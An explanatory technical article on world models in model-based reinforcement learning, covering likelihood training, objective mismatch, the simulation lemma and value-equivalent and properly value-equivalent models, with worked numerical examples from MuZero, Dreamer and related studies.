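# Value-Equivalent and Decision-Aware World Models

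## What a world model is for and how it is normally trained

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action in a given situation. The agent, which may be a robot or a game-playing program, can then compare courses of action without carrying them out, which is especially useful when real trials are slow or can break hardware. Most world models are trained to predict the agent's next observation as accurately as possible. Value-equivalent and decision-aware models are trained more narrowly, to get right the quantities used in decisions, chiefly expected future reward. The best-known example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games by planning with a simulator it has learned.

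The term "world model" is used loosely. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes uses ranging from a compact model for planning to a source of predicted rewards inside a robot's controller. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) counts any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, and notes that a model need not reproduce every detail of its object. For example, a mathematical model of the atmosphere captures the aspects that bear on the forecast. Planning needs a world model in a narrower sense, one that takes an action as input and predicts its consequences. Zhu notes that without this input, a predictor averages over the behavior in its data, so it cannot give separate predictions for a left turn and a right turn. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) allows the predictions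 to be of pixels, physical variables or symbols, or of rewards and values alone.

### States, rewards and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. At each time step the agent is in a *state* s, a description of the situation complete enough that the past adds nothing to a forecast of the future. It takes an *action* a, receives a number r, the *reward*, and lands in a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A *policy* π is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less: at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 percent of its weight. The *value function* of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state:

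v_π(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ], starting in s and following π.

Nobody has to add up an infinite series to find it. The *Bellman operator* of a policy, written T_π, takes any guess v at the values and returns a better one by looking a single step ahead:

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ], with a drawn from π and s′ from p.

The Bellman operator for a policy π updates the value of each state to the expected reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. If the operator is applied repeatedly, any initial guess converges to v_π, the policy's value function. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) builds its theory on this standard fact.

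A small example from Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, is enough to do one update by hand. Five squares lie in a column, and the agent can move up or down. The two end squares finish the episode. Entering the bottom one pays 1, and every other move pays 0. Call the three middle squares 1, 2 and 3, with 3 next to the goal, and take the policy "always move down" with γ = 0.9. Murphy's moves always succeed. To bring in some chance, suppose that square 2 is slippery, so that the move down works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The current guess is that square 3 is worth 1 and the other two nothing. The Bellman update for square 2 is then

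0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.72.

A second update replaces the last zero with 0.72 and gives 0.85, and further updates settle near 0.88. To find the best policy rather than the value of a given one, the agent takes the maximum over actions at each step instead of averaging over the policy's choices as T_π does. Repeating this update converges to the highest value any policy can reach.

The calculation needed the numbers 0.8 and 0.2, but in most problems the agent does not know such numbers. *Model-free* methods estimate values directly from experienced rewards, without using them. *Model-based* methods learn an approximate reward function and approximate transition probabilities, and use these in the Bellman operator in place of the true ones. Grimm and colleagues call this learned pair a model.

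### Acting, fitting and planning

Model-based agents work in a loop. The agent acts for a while and stores each transition as a record (s, a, r, s′). It fits the model to this data, uses the model to improve its choice of actions, and then acts again. For example, the system in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) first collects data by moving randomly and fits a neural network to it. The system then uses the network to find a promising sequence of actions, executes only the first action, records the outcome, and plans again. It periodically refits the network on the old and new data together.

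The loop goes back to Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, he tested agents in a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a single rewarded goal. For every real step, an agent also took 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps inside its learned model and learned from them as if they had happened. An agent that took 100 hypothetical steps generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without hypothetical steps had learned only the last move before the goal, while the planning agent already had a policy for a large part of the maze.

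The agent has to alternate between collecting data, fitting the model and planning, because its policy determines which data it collects. Murphy explains that collecting data and fitting the model only once often works badly, since the new policy may lead to states that are missing from the data, where the model's predictions are unreliable.

How does the fitting step work? The usual answer is *likelihood training*. In the form that *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives for Dyna, one looks for the model parameters θ that make this sum over the N stored transitions as large as possible:

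Σᵢ log p_θ(s′ᵢ, rᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ).

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened next. The likelihood *loss* is the same sum with a minus sign, so lower is better. If the store holds 100 attempts to move down from the slippery square, of which 80 succeeded, a model that puts the chance of success at q scores 80 log q + 20 log(1 − q). The score is −69 at q = 0.5 and reaches its maximum of −50 at q = 0.8. At q = 0.99 it falls to −93, because the overconfident model assigned each of the 20 failures a probability of only one in a hundred.

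A model scores well when the probabilities it assigns match how often each outcome occurred. With plenty of data, the best score goes to the model with the smallest average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the true transition probabilities. This divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The average is taken over the states and actions in the stored data, so a situation that occurs a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as one that occurs once. It also covers the whole of the next state, including details that have no bearing on reward, which is the first objection critics of likelihood training raise.

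### Planning by tree search

The two main uses of a fitted model are planning and speeding up the training of a policy, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides the field the same way. Dyna uses the model for training. The model generates imagined experience, an ordinary learning algorithm trains a policy on it, and the policy then acts without planning. Planning at decision time is slower, but it helps when goals vary. The agent uses the reward function only when it plans, so the 2017 neural-network system could pursue new goals with the model it already had.

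Tree search is the kind of decision-time planning that MuZero uses. In its simplest form, the search lists every action and every possible next state down to some depth, sums the rewards along each path, adds an estimated value for the final state, and returns the first action of the best path. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. With three states and two actions, a search ten steps deep has about 60 million paths.

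*Monte Carlo tree search* grows only the promising parts of the tree. Each round starts at the current state and walks down the tree built so far. At every node it follows the action with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c √( log N(s) / N(s, a) ).

Here Q(s, a) is the average result of that action so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(s) is the total for the state, and c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favors actions it has rarely tried. When the search moves beyond the known tree, the model supplies the next state, a value function estimates that state's value, and the search uses the estimate to update the averages along the path. Suppose c = 1, and one action has averaged 0.5 over ten tries while another has averaged 0.4 on its only try. The formula gives 0.99 for the first and 1.95 for the second, so the search tries the second next. After a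 fixed number of rounds, the agent takes the action with the best results, observes what actually happens, and starts again. Later programs also weight the second term by a learned policy's probability for each action, which narrows the tree further.

In a board game with known rules, every branch of the search tree is correct. With a learned model, each step down the tree is predicted from the previous prediction, so errors accumulate. *World Models* (2026) describes this as a long-standing difficulty that is worst when the inputs are images.

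### Observations and latent states

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent sees the state. A robot with a camera sees only an image, which doesn't show what is behind the door or how fast the trolley is rolling, so its model has to work from the history of observations and actions. One option is to predict the next image itself. Even a small frame of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors contains 150,528 numbers. Murphy notes that a typical image encoder compresses these into about a thousand.

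A *latent model* makes its predictions in the smaller space. An encoder turns the history into a list of numbers z, the *latent state*, and the model predicts the next z from the current z and the action, so planning doesn't require generating images. Zhu warns against confusing z with the true state of the environment, because the agent constructs z and the two need not correspond one to one.

Predicting the next latent state is not a sufficient training target on its own, because an encoder that returns the same constant for every history makes that state perfectly predictable but gives the agent no information. Something else has to keep z informative. PlaNet, which plans in latent space, and its successor Dreamer, which trains a policy on imagined latent trajectories, add a decoder that must reconstruct the observation from z. The model therefore computes in latent space but is still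 trained to reproduce the whole image. Other latent models drop the decoder and use different targets, such as the reward.

### On-path and off-path

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a lobby to a mail room. Two corridors connect them, north and south, and the robot always takes the north one. After a thousand trips, its store holds plenty of data about the north corridor, including the door that sticks and the busy hour before lunch. States and actions that the current policy regularly reaches, like those in the north corridor, are *on-path*. The south corridor is *off-path* because the policy rarely or never goes there. If no earlier policy went there either, the likelihood sum has no term for it, so two models that differ only in whether a brick wall blocks the south corridor get the same score.

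Planning means comparing what an agent usually does with what it could do instead, so a planner needs predictions for situations outside the agent's usual behavior. *Learning Dynamics Model in Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating the Long Term Future* (2019) states that a model trained on a fixed set of trajectories captures only their distribution, and that planning with it yields poor actions. Having a robot explore at random helps only a little, because it spends much of its time in places the model already predicts well.

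Sutton ran a version of the two corridors in 1990. His agents learned a maze with only a long route to the goal. After 3,000 steps, he opened a shortcut and left the long route open. Of three Dyna systems, only the one with an exploration bonus found the shortcut. The bonus is an extra reward that grows with the time since the agent last tried an action. It slightly lowered the system's rate of reward while the maze stayed the same.

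There is a theorem that puts the two kinds of error side by side. As Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state it, let ε_M be a bound on the model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the environment on the states and actions that the *behavior policy*, the one that collected the data, visits. Let ε_π bound the divergence of a new policy from the behavior policy in any state. If no reward is larger than R in size, the new policy's expected return inside the model differs from its return in the environment by at most

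√2 γ R / (1 − γ)² × ( √ε_M + 2 √ε_π ).

Likelihood training reduces the first term, which is the standard reason for using it. The second term grows as the new policy moves away from the old one. For the robot, a policy that turns south has an infinite divergence from one that never does, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. The guarantee is weak even on-path. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and a model divergence of only 0.01, the first term alone allows an error of 12.7, although no return can exceed 10.

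More data would help the robot with its south corridor, but it would not make the model right everywhere. Wei and colleagues observe that in complex environments the error may stay above zero even with unlimited data, because the model is too small or has the wrong form to represent the environment. Murphy calls this the problem of a small agent in a big world and thinks it nearly always applies. Some errors will therefore remain, and the choice of training loss helps determine where they occur.

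## Why accurate prediction does not guarantee good decisions

A model that is exactly right about rewards and next states produces the same Bellman updates as the environment. It therefore gives every policy its true value, and planning with it finds the best policy. No learned model is exactly right, so the case for likelihood training also assumes that small errors in prediction cause only small errors in value.

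### The simulation lemma

That claim is a theorem, the *simulation lemma*. The bound in the first section is a later refinement of it that allows for a change of policy. The original lemma measures the error of a prediction by *total variation*, the amount of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If a move down from the slippery square succeeds with probability 0.8 and the model puts the chance at 0.75, the total variation error is 0.05. Suppose that this error is at most e for every state and action, that the model has the rewards right, and that all rewards lie between 0 and R. Then the value of any policy inside the model differs from its true value by at most

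γ e R / (1 − γ)².

The proof first bounds the value of any state by R/(1 − γ), the value of collecting the top reward forever. Misplacing a share e of the probability at one step therefore changes the value by at most γ e R/(1 − γ). The model can make the same mistake at every later step, and summing the discounted errors multiplies the one-step bound by 1/(1 − γ).

The bound shrinks to zero with e, as the case for likelihood training requires, but it is very loose when the agent looks far ahead. If γ = 0.99, R = 1 and e = 0.01, meaning the model misplaces one percent of the probability at each step, the bound is 99. The largest possible value is 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would require an e of about 0.0001.

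Part of this looseness comes from the proof. It charges the model with a fresh error at every step, and over a long horizon the charges add up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead tracked the probability that the model still has in the right place, which is at least (1 − e)ᵗ after t steps. For rewards between 0 and 1 they obtained the bound

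1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)).

With the same numbers, the improved bound on the value error is 49.7. No one can tighten this bound further, because a simple example reaches it. Suppose an agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the model wrongly predicts a one percent chance per step of slipping into a dead end with no reward. The true value is 100, and the model's estimate is about 50. A planner can lose up to twice the value error, because the model can underestimate the best policy and overestimate a worse one. Even the improved bound therefore allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100.

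If the dead end also gave a reward of 1 at every step, the model would misplace the same one percent of probability and get the same likelihood score on the transitions, but its value error would be zero. The size of the value error depends on where the misplaced probability goes, and neither total variation nor likelihood accounts for this.

### Objective mismatch

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *objective mismatch* for the gap between what a model is trained for, predictive accuracy, and what it is used for, good decisions. The researchers looked for this gap in PETS, then a leading system, which fits neural networks by likelihood and plans by sampling many action sequences and refining the best ones. The tasks were cartpole, in which a cart must keep a pole upright, and half-cheetah, a simulated running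 robot.

They gathered 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models. For each model they computed the likelihood it assigned to three sets of test data, and they recorded the average reward over ten trials when PETS planned with it. The first set came from expert runs and the second from PETS's own runs. The third covered the whole space of states and actions, with an even grid for cartpole and random samples for half-cheetah. Lambert and colleagues found these correlations between likelihood and reward:

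| Test data | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| PETS's own runs | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

In cartpole, a model's likelihood predicts reward fairly well on expert trajectories but not over the whole space. This makes sense because a planner that stays near the expert's path gains little from accuracy elsewhere. In half-cheetah, by contrast, the models split into two clusters on the expert data, which Lambert and colleagues connect with an early failure from which the robot cannot recover. They argue that if the usual assumptions held, every correlation between likelihood and reward would be perfect. Noise in the simulation could explain imperfect correlations, but not easily those near zero.

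The mismatch also appeared within single training runs. When the team trained cartpole models on the grid data and tested the planner after every pass through the data, reward peaked well before validation error reached its minimum, then declined while the error was still slowly falling. The standard practice of keeping the version with the lowest validation error would therefore not select the best version for planning here.

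They also deliberately attacked a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176. They adjusted only its last layer, about one percent of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward while heavily penalizing any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the actions planned with the original and altered models looked much alike except for a spike at step 25.

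The attack proves that such models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them, since Lambert and colleagues searched for them deliberately. However, a planner also searches for actions with high predicted reward, whether or not the prediction is correct. *Mismatched No More*, a later paper on the problem, points out that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. Average accuracy is therefore not enough to tell which of two models leads to better behavior.

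Lambert and colleagues also proposed keeping the likelihood loss but giving more weight to the transitions that matter for the task. For each stored transition, they computed the distance d to the nearest of 200 points on an expert trajectory and multiplied the loss by a weight proportional to e^(−d), which was greatest on the trajectory and almost zero at the edge of the space. The reweighted models earned more reward with small datasets, but their results became more variable with larger ones. Staying too close to the expert's path also hurt, because the model must still work when the planner strays slightly from that path.

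But computing the weights requires the optimal trajectory, which the planner is supposed to find. Lambert and colleagues considered weighting each state by its reward, which is always available. They expected this to concentrate the model's accuracy near the goal and neglect the route there. In the column of squares from the first section, for example, only the move into the bottom square earns a reward, so a reward-weighted loss would give no weight to the slippery square that the agent has to cross first.

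### Errors that reach the decision

Lambert and colleagues compared models that differed in many ways at once. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) isolated the effect of where errors occur by holding their total size nearly constant. Its agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Twelve numbers describe the state. The six that matter give the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six don't affect the reward, and describe a color, a bit that flips at every step and two moving distractors.

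They built 48 models by taking the true rules of this world and adding chosen amounts of noise to the relevant and irrelevant numbers. Seven neural networks trained on recorded moves brought the total to 55. One standard planner then used each model. To score the models, Wang and colleagues defined *decision-relevant prediction error*. Let s_tj be the true value of number j after t steps, ŝ_tj the model's prediction, and w_j a weight that is zero for irrelevant numbers. Over H = 10 steps the score is

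E[ (1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝ_tj − s_tj)² ].

Equal weights on all twelve numbers turn the same formula into total error.

Across the 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error. A correlation of −1 would mean that the model with the least error planned best, the model with the second least planned second best, and so on. One model had noise only on irrelevant numbers. Its total error was 0.151, and it succeeded 97 percent of the time, the same as a model without noise. Another model had most of its noise on relevant numbers. Its total error was nearly the same, at 0.152, but it succeeded only 37 percent of the time.

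Some errors in relevant numbers were also harmless. The planner rounded predicted positions to whole squares, so success stayed at 97 percent with noise of up to a tenth of a square. As the noise grew, more predictions landed in the wrong square and success fell. Relevance also depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues made the color determine which of two goals was safe, noise on the color reduced success from 97 to 82 percent.

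Much of this result follows from the experiment's design. The planner read only the six relevant numbers and scored predicted states with the exact optimal values, so noise on the other six numbers could not have changed its choices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on decision-relevant information by definition. They contribute a measurement of how poorly total error ranks models when the errors fall in different places.

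The larger limitation is that they knew which numbers mattered because they had built the world. An engineer would have to estimate relevance, so they also tried this by fitting a value function with the help of a learned model and measuring how much the value changed when they altered each number. The estimates put 39 to 42 percent of the weight on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting score did no better than total error. Small mistakes about relevance can have large effects. Adding only the color to the correct list weakened the correlation in the 48 noise models from −0.98 to −0.45.

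The measure also failed on the seven trained networks. Both kinds of error had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so the models with larger errors tended to plan better, though seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion. In a separate test, a network trained on 12,000 random moves had small average errors on every number but never reached the goal. Random moves seldom pick up the key. After a pickup, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for the "carrying" number, below the 0.5 needed to open the door, so it predicted that every plan through the door would fail. An average over the data can hide a mistake about one rare event, even when the average covers only relevant numbers.

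### Four kinds of remedy

Without an expert trajectory or a list of relevant variables, the agent has to work out which errors matter as it learns. Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on this problem and sorted them into four groups.

*Distribution correction* keeps the likelihood loss but reweights the data. PDML, for instance, gives more weight to transitions collected by policies similar to the current one. This resembles Lambert and colleagues' remedy but doesn't require an expert, because PDML bases the weights on the agent's own policy and updates them as that policy improves.

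*Control as inference* fits the model and the policy to a single objective. It treats success as already observed and infers which actions and transitions would make it likely. In one version, the fitted model gives each next state a probability proportional to its true probability times e^V, where V is the value of that state, so the model is deliberately optimistic. This may speed up learning by drawing the policy toward high-value states, and a correction term in the objective discourages the policy from relying on transitions that the environment doesn't support.

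*Value equivalence* trains the model only to give the right values. Wei and colleagues found this to be the most common approach. It includes MuZero and the value-aware losses, which penalize a prediction error only to the extent that it changes the predicted value.

*Differentiable planning* makes the planner part of the network. Training can then trace an error in the final values, or a shortfall in reward, back through the planning steps and adjust the model's parameters directly. One such method, Optimal Model Design, from Nikishin and colleagues, outperformed likelihood training in cartpole and in one simulated robot task when the model's size was restricted or distracting inputs were added. One would expect a decision-aware loss to help in these conditions, because a small model that uses capacity on irrelevant details has less left for the details that matter.

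### In defense of likelihood training

A theoretical argument also supports likelihood training. Wei and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent, which keeps a probability for every possible model of its environment, can in principle get all the information it needs for learning and acting from one-step transitions, so it would not need a decision-aware loss. However, such an agent has to plan with its full uncertainty about the model, which generally takes too much computation to be practical.

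A more practical argument is that an agent often can't know what will matter. A model trained on observations learns from every step, including the many steps before the first reward. Leaving out irrelevant variables can also make a learned simulator unstable. In the gridworld study, one network was trained with a loss that ignored the six irrelevant numbers. It had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven networks but succeeded only 4 percent of the time. The network used its own outputs as inputs for the next prediction, and Wang and colleagues found that its imagined trajectories drifted away from its training data.

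The main empirical defense is the Dreamer line of agents. As *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) sets out the loss of DreamerV3, the model pays

−ln p(x | z, h) − ln p(r | z, h) − ln p(c | z, h),

where x is the image, r is the reward, c records whether the episode continues, z is the latent state and h is a summary of the history. Further terms train the model to predict the next z. The reward thus has a place in the loss, but it is a single number beside the thousands that make up an image.

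Its successor, Dreamer 4, is a harder test of the learned model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained one network to compress and reconstruct Minecraft video frames, and another to predict the compressed frames by removing noise from corrupted versions. The target is still the observation, although this is not strictly likelihood training. They then trained the system to predict rewards and imitate the recorded players, froze the model, and improved the policy entirely inside it. The agent was the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It used a hundredth of the data that OpenAI's earlier offline agent, VPT, used.

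The model learned mostly from video without action labels and needed labels for only a small part of the footage. A model trained with a loss on only reward and value could have learned nothing from video without rewards. However, every imagined trajectory began from a recorded situation, and a penalty kept the policy close to the recorded players' behavior. The experiment shows that a model trained on observations can support real improvement near its data. It didn't include a value-equivalent model trained on the same recordings, so it cannot show which approach is better.

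AI agents have also since gone further in Minecraft than Dreamer 4. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reported that four general-purpose agents finished the game in 27 hours by writing 2,783 programs. The agents played live and controlled their characters through a software library, so their success has little bearing on how to train a world model from recorded images.

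An agent can score well even when its world model is poor. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents that learn from images, including DreamerV3 and STORM. They froze each agent's finished model, trained a new policy inside it from scratch, and tested that policy in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. DreamerV3's score fell from −5.5 to −20.9, and STORM's fell from 18.7 to −21. In 23 of 26 Atari games, the new DreamerV3 policies did worse than the original agent. In the simulated Pong games, the ball vanished or turned around in mid-flight for no reason.

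Lu and colleagues suggest that such models could still produce strong players because fresh experience kept correcting them as the policy changed, so they needed to be right only near the current policy. To test this, they froze the models partway through training and kept training the policies. DreamerV3 and one other agent got worse, which fits this explanation, but Simulus did not, so the explanation is at best partial.

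They also suspected that the small Pong ball contributes too little to an image loss for the model to learn it properly. When they added a separate penalty for errors on the ball, new policies trained inside the models improved by 6 to 12 points in four of the five cases, though all stayed far below a perfect score. This penalty applies Lambert and colleagues' reweighting to parts of an image, and it has a similar weakness because someone has to specify that the ball matters.

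Mismatch may be tolerable for an agent with one fixed task. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a model that fits only the current policy's data is often good enough in that case, but the problem becomes critical when the environment changes.

Direct comparisons between the two approaches are hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues report that TD-MPC2, which predicts rewards, values and its own next latent state without reconstructing images, substantially outperformed DreamerV3 on 104 continuous control tasks in 2023. But the agents also use their models differently. According to *VIGOR* (2026), TD-MPC2 plans with its model each time it acts, while DreamerV3 uses its model to train a policy in advance. The difference in scores could come from the planning as much as from what the models learned to predict.

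## Value equivalence: when two models are interchangeable for planning

Value equivalence gives an exact meaning to the idea that a model may misplace probability as long as the values come out right. Grimm and colleagues defined it in 2020 for a chosen set of policies Π and a chosen set of functions V, where a function is any assignment of numbers to states. Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to Π and V if

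T_π v = T̃_π v for every policy π in Π and every function v in V.

Here T_π and T̃_π are the Bellman operators that the two models produce for the policy π. Usually one model is the *true model*, which has the environment's own rewards and transition probabilities, and the other is learned. A planner that uses only the policies in Π and the functions in V then gets the same numbers from the learned model as from the environment.

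Suppose an action always leads to state B, but a learned model predicts that it leads to A or C with equal probability. Let the value function v assign 0 to A, 5 to B and 10 to C. The expected value of the next state is 5 in the environment, and it is also 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 in the model. If the model predicts the reward correctly, the two Bellman updates are identical. Yet the model gets the worst possible likelihood score, because it assigns zero probability to B, which occurs every time.

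If the value of C changes from 10 to 2, the model's prediction falls to 1, while the true figure is still 5. The transitions in the model and the environment have not changed, so equivalence must also depend on which functions the planner will use. Those functions depend on the agent's goal and on what it does later.

### How the set of equivalent models shrinks

Adding a policy to Π or a function to V adds conditions, so the set of equivalent models can only shrink or stay the same. The true model meets every condition, and it is the only model left when Π contains all policies and V contains all functions.

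In a small environment this happens quickly. With three states, two actions and rewards the agent already knows, a model has to supply three probabilities for each of the six combinations of state and action. The three probabilities sum to one, so only two are free, which makes 12 free numbers in all. Requiring the model to match the environment on one non-constant function, for both actions, adds one equation per combination and leaves 6 free numbers.

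In the example above, the models that pass this test are those that predict A and C with probability q each and B otherwise, for any q up to one half. A second function rules out every q except 0, as long as it isn't just the first one rescaled and shifted by a constant. For example, the function with C = 2 has an expected value of 5 − 8q under these models, which equals the true 5 only when q = 0.

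Grimm and colleagues prove a bound for the general case. With |S| states, |A| actions, m policies that differ sufficiently in every state and k linearly independent functions, the number of free parameters is at most

|S| ( |S| |A| − m k ).

For three states, two actions and two policies, the bound is 12 with one function, 6 with two and 0 with three. It is looser than the direct count because its proof does not use the fact that probabilities sum to one. This fact ensures that every model predicts constant functions correctly, so it has the same effect as requiring the model to match one function.

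The same algebra reduces the number of conditions that training has to enforce. The Bellman update for a policy that mixes actions is the weighted average of the updates for each action, so a model that is right about "always take action a" for every a is right about all policies. Likewise, a match on two functions guarantees a match on any weighted sum of them. If an agent represents values as weighted sums of ten fixed features, matching on those ten features is enough, however many states there are.

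### What likelihood training can miss

Grimm and colleagues prove that when a model class can't represent the environment exactly, the maximum-likelihood model may not be value equivalent, even when the class contains a model that is.

They illustrate this with three states. Every move into state 1 gives a reward of 1, and all actions in states 2 and 3 lead straight back to state 1. The agent's choice therefore matters only in state 1, where each action has its own probabilities of staying or of going to state 2 or 3. States 2 and 3 have the same future, so they have the same value under every policy. Bellman updates preserve this equality, so a planner that starts with equal values for the two states never encounters a value function that distinguishes them. To plan correctly, a model needs only the probability that each action keeps the agent in state 1.

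Now suppose the model must give states 1 and 3 the same probability for each action in state 1. It has one free parameter θ per action and predicts states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1 − θ)/2, θ and (1 − θ)/2. If an action really stays in state 1 with probability 0.4 and goes to state 2 with probability 0.6, the likelihood is highest at θ = 0.6. The predicted probabilities are then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which halves the chance of the reward. Setting θ = 0.2 gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and every policy then has its correct value. Likelihood training does not find this solution because it uses the only free parameter to match how often state 2 occurs.

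Sometimes the restricted class contains no equivalent model. Grimm and colleagues give an example with two actions, a and b. The table lists the probabilities of reaching states 1, 2 and 3 from state 1.

| | Action a | Action b | Action the planner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |
| Likelihood training | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | b |
| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |

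No model in this class can give state 1 a probability of 0.6, because state 3 would need 0.6 as well. Training for value equivalence gives 0.5, the closest this class allows, which is enough to rank the actions correctly. The likelihood model ranks them in the wrong order. With γ = 0.9, always choosing b instead of a lowers the value of state 1 from about 7.1 to 6.1.

The team then compared the two kinds of training in three environments. Four rooms is a grid of 68 squares where the agent gets a reward of 1 in one corner and a tenth of its moves don't go as intended. In catch, which has 250 states, the agent slides a paddle under a falling ball. The third was a version of cartpole. In each one, the team collected a million transitions with random actions, fitted a model, derived a policy from it and tested the policy in the real environment.

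They limited the size of the four rooms and catch models by restricting their *rank*. In a model of rank k, every transition passes through one of k intermediate points. The current state determines the probability of reaching each point, and the point determines the probabilities of the next state. When k is much smaller than the number of states, the model can't distinguish all the states. For cartpole, they put a similar limit on the layers of a neural network and trained the rival model to minimize the squared error of the predicted next state, a common stand-in for likelihood when transitions are deterministic.

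In four rooms and catch, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies at every size shown in the main results, and the advantage was largest for the smallest models. However, V consisted of the true value functions of randomly generated policies, which the team computed from the environment itself and a learning agent would not have. A second set of experiments is more convincing because it used functions that any agent could produce. In catch these were features that group similar states together, and in cartpole they were untrained neural networks with random weights, five new ones at each training step. Value equivalence again did much better in most settings.

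These environments are small, and a million random moves cover them thoroughly. The experiments therefore support the claim about limited capacity, but they don't test how either kind of model behaves where data is missing.

### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition leaves the choice of functions open. With too few functions, an equivalent model may mislead the planner, while using all of them leaves only the true model, with every irrelevant detail. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to choose functions by looking more than one step ahead.

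Applying the Bellman operator k times gives the expected discounted reward over k steps plus the discounted value of the final state. A model is *order-k* value equivalent if these k-step updates match the environment's. If V contains every function that the updates produce, a match over one step implies a match over k steps. The reverse doesn't hold, because errors within the k steps can cancel.

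A two-state version of an example from the paper shows that a model can be wrong about every transition and every reward and still give the correct values. In the environment, an agent has no choices and alternates between two rooms. It receives a reward of 1 for leaving room 1 and 0 for leaving room 2, and γ = 0.9. In the model, the agent never moves, and it receives 0.526 per step in room 1 and 0.474 per step in room 2. Starting from values of zero, one update for room 1 gives 1 in the environment and 0.526 in the model, so the two are not order-1 equivalent. Two updates from any starting function v give 1 + 0.81 v(room 1) for room 1 in both, and the two also agree for room 2. With further updates, both converge to 5.26 for room 1 and 4.74 for room 2.

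As k grows, the starting function matters less, since the update multiplies it by γᵏ. In the limit only the policy's own value function remains. This leads to the definition of *proper value equivalence*. A model is properly value equivalent with respect to Π if

ṽ_π = v_π for every policy π in Π,

where ṽ_π is the value function of π in the model and v_π is its value function in the environment. The set V has disappeared, and only the policies are left to choose.

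This property also has a one-step test. The value function v_π is the only function that T_π leaves unchanged, so a model gives π the right values exactly when its own operator T̃_π also leaves v_π unchanged. For each policy π, a properly equivalent model's operator therefore has to agree with T_π only on v_π, whereas the older definition with all functions requires them to agree on every function.

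This is why several models can pass even when Π contains all policies. In the earlier example, where the action leads to B, suppose the rest of the episode yields a total reward of 0 from A, 5 from B or 10 from C, whatever the agent does. Each state then has the same value under every policy, and the model that predicts A or C passes for all policies. Earlier, a function with C = 2 ruled this model out, but no policy gives C that value here, so the function is irrelevant. If the agent could make a choice at C that was worth 2, some policy would make it, and the model would fail.

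Grimm and colleagues prove a similar result for irrelevant features. Suppose that a state consists of two parts, x and y, and that the value of every policy in Π depends only on x. A model may then hold y fixed at any constant, so there is at least one properly equivalent model for each possible y. This condition on Π is strict because policies can themselves depend on y. For example, if y records whether a light is on, a policy could turn left when it is on and right when it is off. The value of that policy usually depends on the light, so a model must predict the light to get the value right. If Π includes all policies, a model may therefore have to predict details that no sensible policy would use. In an environment where every state offers a choice that changes its value, requiring proper equivalence for all policies can leave only the true model.

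### Why the surviving models plan well

Planning in any model that is properly equivalent for all policies produces an optimal policy for the environment. Suppose planning in such a model returned a policy P, but another policy Q did better in the environment. The model gives both policies their true values, so Q would also do better in the model, and the planner would not have returned P. All of these models therefore lead to optimal policies, so it doesn't matter which one training finds.

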